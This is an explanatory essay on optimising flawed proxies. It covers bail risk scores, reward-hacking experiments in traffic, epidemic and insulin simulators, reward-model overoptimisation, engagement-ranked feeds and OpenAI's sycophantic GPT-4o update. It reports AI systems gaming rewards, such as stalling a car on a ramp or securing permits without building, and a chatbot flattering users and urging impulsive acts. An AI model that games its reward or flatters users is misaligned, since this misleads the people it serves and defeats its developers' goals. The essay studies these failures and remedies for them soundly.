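Even perfect information about both kinds of error would not always show who had decided better. Suppose a judge and an algorithm each decide which of the same 100 defendants to release. The judge needlessly detains 20 people, and 10 of those released miss court or commit a crime. The algorithm needlessly detains 27, and 7 of those released miss court or commit a crime.

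The algorithm prevents three failures at the cost of seven more needless detentions. It is better only if one failure is worse than 7/3, or about 2.33, needless detentions. The table adds up the harm at different weights, counting each needless detention as 1:

| Weight of one failure | Judge | Algorithm | Less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 27 + 7 = 34 | Judge |
| 2 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 27 + 14 = 41 | Judge |
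| 3 | 20 + 30 = 50 | 27 + 21 = 48 | Algorithm |
| 5 | 20 + 50 = 70 | 27 + 35 = 62 | Algorithm |

More data would make the 20, 10, 27 and 7 more reliable, but would not determine which row to use. Researchers can measure how many days people spend in jail and how many lose their jobs, but they can't work out from court records how many lost jobs are as bad as one burglary. Even the first row, which may look neutral because it only counts errors, assumes that a night in jail for someone harmless is exactly as bad as a crime by someone released.

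Every cutoff on a risk score includes such a weight, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. If a defendant has a probability p of failing and a failure is r times as bad as a needless detention, then release risks a harm of p × r and detention risks a harm of 1 − p. Detention does less harm when

p > 1 / (1 + r)

This assumes that detention always prevents the failure and that detaining someone who would have failed does no harm. Both assumptions favour detention. When r is 2.33, the cutoff is 30%. A court that detains everyone whose risk of failure is above 20% is acting as if one failure were as bad as four needless detentions.

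The formula also requires predicted probabilities that match observed failure rates. If only 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% actually fail, the court is in effect treating one failure as equal to nine needless detentions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of risk scores report whether the predictions match outcomes in this way.

Ben-Michael and colleagues sensibly reported which weights would favour the judge instead of picking one. They inverted the weight, expressing it as the number of failures that equal one needless cash bail. For new arrests, the judge was reliably better than the score alone if a needless bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a new arrest. In the 2024 version of the paper, the thresholds were 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. Below these thresholds, the data couldn't show which was better. The score wasn't reliably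 better at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

The study's main finding, that the score alone did worse than the judge, depends on giving considerable weight to avoiding needless bail. When the outcome is violent crime, the judge is reliably better only if one violent crime is no worse than about three needless cash bails. Many people would consider it much worse than that, and by their values the trial doesn't settle whether the judge or the score is better.

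### Objections to predicting arrest

Some critics object to using arrest as the label. Records show whom the police arrest, not everyone who commits a crime, so arrest is a proxy for crime, much as medical spending was a proxy for illness. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 20 of every 100 released defendants commit a new crime, and police catch half of them in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. The records will show 10 arrests per 100 defendants in the first and 5 in the second, and a model trained on them will rate defendants from the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous.

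American arrest and charging data may well reflect racial bias. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang's *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* cites studies in which police were more likely to search Black people than similar White people, and prosecutors were more likely to charge them with a serious offence. An earlier arrest then raises a defendant's risk score if they are arrested again. Leaving race out of the score doesn't fix this, since age and criminal history are partly related to race. Leaving out gender can also do harm, because it tends to overstate the risk of women, who reoffend less than men with similar records.

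Defenders reasonably reply that judges read the same criminal records. If a court stops using a score because arrests are biased, the judge will still weigh those arrests, in a way that nobody can inspect. A formula at least applies the same weights to everyone, and researchers can test and change it. This is a good argument against going back to unaided judges, but it does little to show that the formula is fair. Unlike the formula, a judge who knows that the police constantly patrol one street can take that into account.

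Another reply is to predict something that depends less on the police. Courts record missed hearings themselves, which is one advantage of the label in the New York study. Arrests for serious violence probably also depend less on where officers patrol than arrests for drug possession do, but they are much rarer. Only about 5% of the Dane County cases led to one, so a model that never predicted such an arrest would be useless despite being right about 95% of the time.

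A deeper objection, which better labels don't answer, is that courts shouldn't jail people for things they haven't done, however accurate the prediction. Defenders of algorithms can only reply that a judge who denies release because someone seems dangerous is also making a prediction, so the objection applies to all preventive detention. Someone who thinks courts should never detain people on a prediction can accept this and oppose detention whether a judge or an algorithm makes the prediction. But most legal systems allow it in some cases, and in those cases accurate predictions are better than inaccurate ones.

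As with patients and extra care, a high risk doesn't mean that stepping in would help. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into those who would stay out of trouble either way, those who would get into trouble either way, and those whom a stricter decision would stop. A court has reason to be strict only with the last group, but the second group gets equally high risk scores. The 2025 analysis has the same weakness, as Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have failed on a signature bond, even if they would also have failed after paying.

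Missed court dates show the problem most clearly. A man who leaves the state to avoid trial gets the same label as a man who can't get time off work for a morning hearing. A text message and an afternoon appointment might bring the second man to court and would cost almost nothing, but a score designed only to help a judge choose between release and cash bail leaves out those options.

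## Simulations of what happens when a proxy is optimised too hard

In a simulation, researchers can write the goal as a formula, called the true reward, then train a program on a flawed substitute and calculate how well it does on both. A court can't do this, because it can't find out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine flawed substitutes in four simulators: a video game and models of traffic, an epidemic and diabetes care. In five of the nine, more capable programs earned a lower true reward than less capable ones.

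### Traffic, an epidemic and insulin

The traffic simulator models a motorway with cars merging from an on-ramp. Most cars follow a standard formula for human driving, which makes them go as fast as they can but slow down near the car ahead. The program controls a few automated cars. It receives the position and speed of each one and of its nearest neighbours, and sets how hard each automated car accelerates or brakes.

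In a simulation of cars merging onto a motorway, the true reward favoured short journeys and smooth driving, and one of the proxies replaced journey time with average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway a little. Larger ones stopped the automated car on the ramp and left it there. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and three are on the ramp. If the three merge, all 23 travel at 20 metres per second. If they never merge, the 20 motorway cars travel at 25 metres per second, and the average speed rises to 21.7 even though the three cars on the ramp never finish their journeys.

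The epidemic simulator uses data from Austin, Texas. Each day the program receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and tightens, loosens or maintains restrictions. The true reward combined health, the economy and the political cost of restrictions, and one proxy left out the political cost. Larger networks trained on this proxy imposed restrictions earlier, before intensive-care wards showed strain. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues counted it as a failure because restrictions without visible illness may cause unrest.

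The third simulator models people with type 1 diabetes, who need insulin to control their blood sugar. Every five minutes the program reads a glucose monitor and chooses a dose. The true reward was the patient's expected costs, and the proxy was a medical measure of risk. Larger networks kept patients safer but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall. At the study's prices, $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 units used.

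*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the same simulator with the roles reversed, with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritised saving money on insulin. A program that spends more to keep a patient safe would therefore fail in the earlier study and succeed in this one. Many public health officials would also regard early restrictions as a success. Researchers must choose what counts as damage before they can measure it exactly in a simulation.

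Not every flawed reward did harm. In the traffic simulation, a reward with too small a penalty for changing lanes led to worse results, but one with too small a penalty for accelerating did not. Undercounting the harm to health in the epidemic simulation did not worsen results either. These differences would have been hard to guess from the formulas. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the networks passed a certain size, so a city that tested a small network, liked the results and then bought a larger one would have had little warning of the drop.

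### A proxy that works until someone optimises it

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that a designer chooses a proxy by picturing ordinary behaviour and picking a measure that correlates with the goal under that behaviour. In ordinary driving, a low average speed usually means a jam, so speed seems a fair substitute for journey time. But drivers almost never stop permanently on a ramp, so ordinary driving provides almost no evidence about how average speed relates to journey time when one does.

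They define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward across the situations that arise under some ordinary behaviour, which they call the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a program trained on the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition is stricter than the everyday one because it excludes a program that improves traffic slightly when it could have improved it a lot.

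The correlation between average speed and the true reward depends on who is driving. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation over whole runs of their own programs, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one from moment to moment under human-like driving. Both findings can be right, but a planner who measured only the positive correlation would conclude that average speed was a sound objective.

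### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

If the trouble comes from situations that ordinary behaviour almost never produces, one remedy is to penalise the program for creating them. Laidlaw and colleagues run the program and the base policy side by side, and train a second neural network to distinguish the situations each one produces. When this network classifies a situation as typical of the program and rare under the base policy, they subtract a penalty from the reward. Then they update the program and repeat. An automated car parked on a ramp is very easy to classify this way, so the penalty for it is large.

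The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. All the scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy without restraint | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, kept close to ordinary behaviour | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
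| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Optimising the proxy without the penalty made traffic 25 times worse than ordinary driving. With the penalty, optimising the proxy produced 84% of the improvement that training on the true reward did in traffic, 86% in the insulin simulator, and only 11% in the epidemic simulator.

Developers of language models usually keep a model close to its usual behaviour by penalising differences in each individual choice. In the insulin simulator, a program can give slightly less than the usual dose every time and incur only a small penalty. But it makes 288 choices a day, and the small cuts add up until the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. Even at its best setting, this penalty didn't improve on ordinary care in the simulator. The more successful penalty compares how often each situation occurs, so it detects the abnormal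 blood sugar itself.

These results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because the researchers chose the best penalty strength for each method using the true reward, which a city wouldn't have. In traffic, the best strength was 0.00004. At half that strength, the median was still good, but at least one of the five runs went badly wrong. At a quarter, the median was −54.35, nearly as bad as with no penalty.

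A cautious designer can set the penalty's strength without knowing the true reward, though. In theory, the maximum strength depends only on how much the proxy varies under ordinary behaviour. In the traffic simulation this maximum was 0.0002, and it produced a score of −1.85, worse than the best result but still better than ordinary driving. In the epidemic simulation, the corresponding strength gave −12.20, almost exactly the same as the policies governments had already used. So it seems reasonable to start with too strong a penalty, although this gives up some or all of the gain.

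### How much improvement the correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true gain. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under ordinary behaviour, and let D measure how far the program's situations differ from ordinary ones. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

where each gain is the improvement over ordinary behaviour, in standard deviations of that reward under ordinary behaviour.

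The measure D is the chi-squared divergence. It is the ratio of how often a situation occurs under the program to how often it occurs ordinarily, averaged over the program's own experience, minus 1. A program that always does something people ordinarily do half the time has a ratio of 2 and a divergence of 1. The divergence is 4 if people do it a fifth of the time, and 999 if they do it one time in a thousand.

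The proof splits the proxy into a part that varies with the goal and a remainder that doesn't. Under ordinary behaviour, the remainder has a variance of 1 − r². The program can raise its score by improving the first part, which helps the goal, or by exploiting the remainder, which may not. Exploiting the remainder requires changing which situations occur, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain from doing so to √((1 − r²) × D). Any proxy gain above this limit must come from the first part.

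Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the program raises the proxy by one standard deviation. Then 1 − r² is 0.64. With a divergence of 1, the program could have got at most 0.8 from the remainder, so the true gain is at least (1 − 0.8)/0.6, or 0.33 standard deviations. With a divergence of 4, it could have got 1.6 from the remainder, and the bound falls to −1, so the program may have improved things but the formula no longer guarantees it.

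The guarantee is useful because it doesn't require anyone to know how the proxy will fail. It does depend on r, which a city could estimate by comparing the proxy with a slower but better measure of what people want, such as residents' own judgements, in a sample of ordinary situations. The sample would only need to include situations that already occur.

Laidlaw and colleagues' proofs also show a weakness in the bound. There are cases in which a program could improve both the proxy and the true reward, yet no program can raise the bound above zero. In those cases the method does no harm, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

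### Preparing for the worst goal that fits the evidence

Many different goals can have a correlation of 0.6 with the same proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a program to do as well as possible on whichever of these goals it does worst on. For each behaviour the program tries, an imaginary opponent picks the true reward that gives that behaviour the lowest score, choosing only from rewards with the required correlation with the proxy. The program then adjusts its behaviour to score better on that reward. They found a formula for the opponent's choice, so a computer doesn't have to search for it.

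Their analysis yields a tighter bound:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(D − proxy gain²)

In the example with a correlation of 0.6, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the second term disappears and the guaranteed gain is 0.6, nearly twice the earlier 0.33. With a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.79, so there is still no guarantee. Both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, 1/0.64 or about 1.56. The new analysis therefore gives a larger guaranteed benefit when a program stays close to ordinary behaviour, but the guarantee doesn't extend any further from that behaviour than before.

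One version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as journey time, noise and emissions. The opponent then chooses a short list of weights that people can read. When it puts nearly all the weight on noise, the plan is most at risk if residents care more about noise than the planners assumed, and the planners could ask residents whether they do.

Liu and colleagues report that their programs beat the earlier method on worst-case reward in all the environments they tested. This is unsurprising, since they trained the programs for worst-case reward. The programs also had higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations, which is better evidence for their method.

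### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI used language models of the GPT-3 generation to measure how performance on the true goal rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised harder. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its judgements, optimised answers against these smaller models, and tracked the gold score.

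Their simplest method of optimisation was to generate n answers and keep the one that the small model scored highest. They measured how far this moved the answers from the original model's with a distance d, the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence. The gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where a is the initial rate of improvement and b is the rate at which over-optimisation eats into it. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the score is 1.6 at a distance of 2, peaks at 2.5 at a distance of 5, and falls back to 1.6 at 8. At 10 all the improvement has gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than if nobody had optimised them. In general the peak is at a/(2b), so halving b doubles both the safe distance and the best score. Larger reward models had a smaller b.

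The researchers chose this formula after looking at up to 1,000 answers per question, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000. This is a smaller extrapolation than it sounds, because sixty times as many answers increase the distance only from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, b × log d replaced b × d, so the score fell more slowly as the distance grew. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. It worked like stopping the training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

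Later work supports the shape of the curve more strongly than its exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested newer methods that learn from people's choices without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements replacing the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a plain quadratic in d fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. They found only that more data helped, and that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

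### Why the curve turns down

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure, where optimisation produces answers unlike any the reward model has learned from. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, but the reward model keeps giving higher scores for length after that. Random error, which causes what Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional failure, can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is the sum of a plan's true benefit and an independent error, both with bell-shaped distributions and equal variance. On average, half of any advantage in the score is then real, so a plan that scores 4 points above average is 2 points better, and one that scores 8 points above is 4 points better. The plan with the highest score is usually not as good as its score suggests, but it still has the highest expected benefit.

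El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimising a measure too hard depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal (the tail of the gap's distribution). They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising too much is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

Suppose a computer scores plans whose true benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The scores are exact except that one plan in 1,000, on average, has a data error that adds between a thousand and a million points. The computer picks the plan with the highest score.

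| Plans compared | Chance that at least one has an error | Average benefit of the chosen plan, if errors are random | The same, if errors affect only plans with benefits from 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 91 | 90 |
| 100 | 10% | 94 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 68 | 43 |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 50 | 10 |

When errors are random, searching through 10,000 plans does no better than picking one blindly. When errors occur only in bad plans, perhaps because the data are worst for land that floods, the search does far worse than a blind pick. The measure is the same in every row and nearly always exact, and it works well for a department that compares a hundred plans. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the difference between the last two columns. It drops the usual assumption that errors are independent of the goal, and shows that the relationship between them matters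 as well as the size of the tail of the error distribution.

#### Features that the proxy leaves out

Optimising a proxy can cause harm even when the data contain no errors, because the proxy can omit things that compete for resources with those it measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a world with limited resources in which people care about several features and the reward covers only some of them. They worked out the exact conditions under which optimising such a reward indefinitely makes people's overall welfare arbitrarily low.

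Suppose a district has 12 hectares to divide among schools, clinics and parks, and residents' benefit is the product of the three areas, so the benefit is zero if any one is missing. A program allocates the land, but its objective is the product of only the school and clinic areas. The district starts with 3 hectares of schools, 3 of clinics and 6 of parks, for a benefit of 54. The program moves land from parks until each has 4 hectares, and the benefit rises to 64. It continues to 5, 5 and 2, where the benefit is 50, and then to 5.9, 5.9 and 0.2, where it is about 7. The objective rises at every step, from 9 to almost 35.

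Because the first step was a real improvement, an agency that checks its results early may gain confidence in a reward that will later do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if they update the objective over time. A council that looked at the district after the first step could add parks to the formula before the program removed any more. San Francisco's officials similarly revised their requirements for school schedules.

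A reward can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that give a little credit for steps towards the goal. Suppose a program that manages public land earns 100 points for each finished housing scheme and then needs 40 months to prepare another site, so it averages at most 2.5 points a month. If the reward also gives 5 points for each month it holds planning permission, the best strategy is to get permission and never build.

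### When a less capable optimiser is better

A bad proxy is more dangerous when the optimiser is more powerful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) take this argument furthest in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an extremely capable agent with a fixed objective that scores outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. Under their assumptions, random behaviour is safe because it achieves little, but competent pursuit of a slightly wrong objective leads to disaster unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want.

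Their formula for the minimum information, in bits, multiplies a number that grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer by 1/p, where p is the best chance an agent has, on average, of bringing about any particular outcome. The objective has to rank many acceptable outcomes because most of them will turn out to be impossible. Suppose that the agent must achieve a value of at least 0.5, that optimising an arbitrary objective would give about 0.01, and that p is one in a million. The first number is then about 2.3 bits, and the minimum is 2.3 million bits. Someone who says which of two outcomes is better provides at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons.

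That is far too many for a town council but not for a large company. The researchers think realistic figures are much higher, because a full description of one outcome might take terabytes. But their main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, yet someone who learns that residents hate one flooded street can guess how they feel about the next. The researchers extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that little changes, because each group may be as hard to reach as a single outcome. This step seems the least secure, and the whole result depends heavily on it.

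Another of their theorems, which they call Goldilocks' law, is more encouraging. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation that together do better than the starting point. The only condition is that some of the equally plausible default behaviours are in fact better than others. So it can make sense to use a poor proxy with a weak optimiser, as in the table of plans, where a search through a hundred did better than a search through ten thousand. Designers can't use the theorem to work out how much optimisation is right or how large the gain will be.

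Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI should therefore accept a limit on optimisation. The experiments partly support them. Pan and colleagues saw sudden drops that earlier results gave no sign of. Gao and colleagues, however, found smooth curves that they could extrapolate, and their larger language model over-optimised no more than the smaller one, though they compared only two sizes. They could draw these curves only because they had the gold score. An agency with an equally good measure of its goal wouldn't need to predict the breaking point, because it could check the measure from time to time and stop optimising when it began to fall.

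Agencies without such a measure might look for odd behaviour instead. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a new program's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. They gave each detector pairs of programs, one acceptable and one harmful, and counted how often it rated the harmful one as more suspicious. In the epidemic simulator, one detector did this 88% of the time and another 45%, slightly worse than chance. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, so an agency would have to pick the right detector without knowing what kind of failure to expect.

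### When ordinary behaviour is the problem

Keeping close to ordinary behaviour is the best-supported remedy in these studies, but it depends on that behaviour being good. The insulin simulator started from a good dosing method that its designers had tuned, and the traffic simulator started from human driving, which mostly works. The epidemic simulator had a poor starting point, based partly on what governments did during the pandemic. Training on the true reward improved the score from −12.26 to −2.65, while the program that stayed close to the starting point reached only −11.17. Measuring closeness by situations alone, without the actions taken in them, raised the best result to −10.24, still only about a fifth of the improvement from training on the true reward.

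Cities often turn to optimisation because they are in this position. In Boston, staying close to the old school start times would have preserved their bias towards richer neighbourhoods as well as families' routines. A penalty for change discourages correcting an injustice as much as it discourages disrupting routines that people rely on.

The guarantee is also about an average, which can hide harm to one neighbourhood, as the average travel distance of New York's fire engines can. If fairness between neighbourhoods is part of the goal, the true reward used to measure the correlation has to include it.

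The simulators also leave out some of the ways people respond to change. The other drivers follow a fixed formula, so they never move house when a road gets faster, and nobody learns to game the measure. Gao and colleagues likewise say that their experiments don't capture adversarial failure, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward. The true reward in the traffic simulator is largely journey time, so a program that scored perfectly on it could still encourage people to drive more, as California's old delay rule did.

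The bound also requires that the program do only things that occur in ordinary behaviour. If a city has no bus lanes, a plan that includes them has infinite divergence, and the guarantee does not cover it. The city could widen its reference by adding streets from other places, much as the epidemic researchers combined the strategies of several governments. It would then have to check that the proxy follows the goal on those streets too, and decide which other cities its residents would want theirs to resemble.

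## Social feeds and chatbots trained on clicks and approval

In those simulations, researchers could calculate the true reward. Companies that run social media feeds and chatbots can't, although they optimise systems used by hundreds of millions of people. They say they want to be of value to the user, but nobody can measure that directly. They therefore optimise feeds for clicks and replies, and chatbots for users' approval. Clicks and replies also sell advertising, so a social media company has a reason to favour them even when they don't reflect value to the user.

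### How a feed scores a post

A ranking algorithm decides which posts a user sees first. For each post it might show, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to take various actions. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten of them, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The algorithm multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

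score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

helloai's commentary *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* lists two of Twitter's weights from 2023. A reply that the post's author engaged with counted for about 75 points, and a report to the moderators counted for about −369. The table uses these two weights, along with invented weights for likes and other replies and invented probabilities for two posts.

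| Action | Weight | A friend's holiday photo | An insult aimed at a political party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 3% |
| Reply | 15 | 1% | 5% |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Score | | 0.50 | 1.16 |

The insult ranks first, although the user is nearly seven times as likely to like the photo. A furious reply earns as many points as a friendly one. The penalty for reports corrects this only slightly, because few people report a post that merely annoys them.

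Twitter, now called X, has since rebuilt the system. PPC Land reports that the version X published in January 2026 uses a neural network adapted from the language model Grok-1. According to helloai, the 2023 system relied on hundreds of hand-designed features, while the May 2026 release is essentially one model. A better model can predict replies more accurately, but that doesn't make replies a better measure of what people want, just as a perfect prediction of medical costs would still have been a poor guide to illness.

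### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter users wanted the tweets its algorithm chose for them (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw all of these in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also rated its hostility towards the other side.

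People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets in any feed, so the algorithm's effect has to be measured against the newest-first feed. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations.

| | Algorithm compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or author's political opponents | +0.24 |
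| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.47 would mean that a tweet from the algorithm's feed was angrier than one from the newest-first feed about 63% of the time. Readers also felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had expected the increase in happiness but thought anger would fall, since platforms benefit when users come back.

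Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better, so engagement had some value as a proxy. It failed for political tweets, where people reacted most to the ones they would rather not have seen. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so a company that looked only at usage would have judged it a success.

The audit covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. However, a later study found a similar mismatch by a different method. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than those that matched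 them.

### Ranking by what users say they want

The obvious fix is to ask people what they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then keeping the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

The feed became less partisan, but almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side. It also showed readers less hostility towards their own side, as they had asked, but about as much towards their opponents. Whether this is a failure depends on the goal. The feed suits a user who wants a pleasant evening, but it may not suit a country whose citizens need to hear opposing views.

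Only three scores were possible, so many tweets tied, and the simulation broke ties at random. Breaking ties instead in favour of tweets without hostility towards political opponents, a small addition to the objective, sharply reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. The test used only about twenty tweets per person, though, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them.

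Other researchers let users set the objective. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built controls for weighting the values users wanted their feed to express, and tested them in experiments with 141 and 250 participants. The new feeds matched people's values and differed greatly from engagement-based ones. The Stanford team has built a browser extension with a similar purpose, but Ziv Epstein, who led the team's study, warns that it could produce feeds that merely reflect personal tastes.

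### Living with a different feed

A survey rating doesn't measure how months of using a feed affect someone. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 finished the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no measurable effect on life satisfaction.

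Switching the algorithm on also moved users' views on policy and current events by about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no comparable effect, because people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. This suggests that the Twitter audit may have understated the algorithm's influence, since the algorithm had probably also affected which accounts appeared in the newest-first feed.

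Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment there with 2,000 users over the eight weeks around the 2024 American election. Compared with a chronological feed, a feed ranked by predicted engagement raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. A third feed gave less prominence to the most prolific posters and to posts likely to be toxic. Its users saw less toxic content than those on the engagement feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more.

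That is encouraging, but the comparison was with the researchers' own imitation of a commercial algorithm, which may have been easier to beat than one a company had tuned for years. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment on real commercial feeds, which used a browser extension to rearrange what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Some participants kept the normal ranking, and the rest got one of five alternatives. For example, one alternative added news from credible sources, and another moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults down.

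On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That is small, but the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Stafford speculates in *Another algorithm is possible* that X had become so infuriating that people welcomed the relief, though Stray says his team doesn't know why use rose there.

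The rankings made participants a little less hostile to their opponents, as the researchers wanted, but participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their wellbeing didn't measurably change. A platform that aimed only to please each user would have little reason to adopt the rankings. The extension worked only on desktop computers. Changing the rankings for everyone might have a larger effect, because people would also start to write different posts.

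### Training a chatbot on approval

Chatbot developers usually train the reward model on comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and training adjusts the model's scores so that they predict these choices. If answer A has a score of a and answer B has a score of b, the predicted chance that someone prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%.

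The reward model learns whatever the chosen answers have in common. Suppose that when two answers are equally accurate, people pick the more flattering one 60% of the time. The formula then scores the more flattering answer about 0.4 points higher. The bias is mild in a single comparison, but the chatbot can gain those 0.4 points on every answer by flattering the user.

### The update that flattered users

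In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written principles, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

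OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on main signal / thumbs-up | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

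The main signal scores the candid answer higher in both rows, but in the second row it no longer determines the outcome. A developer who tested each signal separately would find nothing wrong with either.

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which include mathematics, coding and general helpfulness, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery, but none of the tests they used to decide whether to release a model measured it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style.

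Despite a vague unease about the model, the company released it because the numbers were good and users had responded well. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

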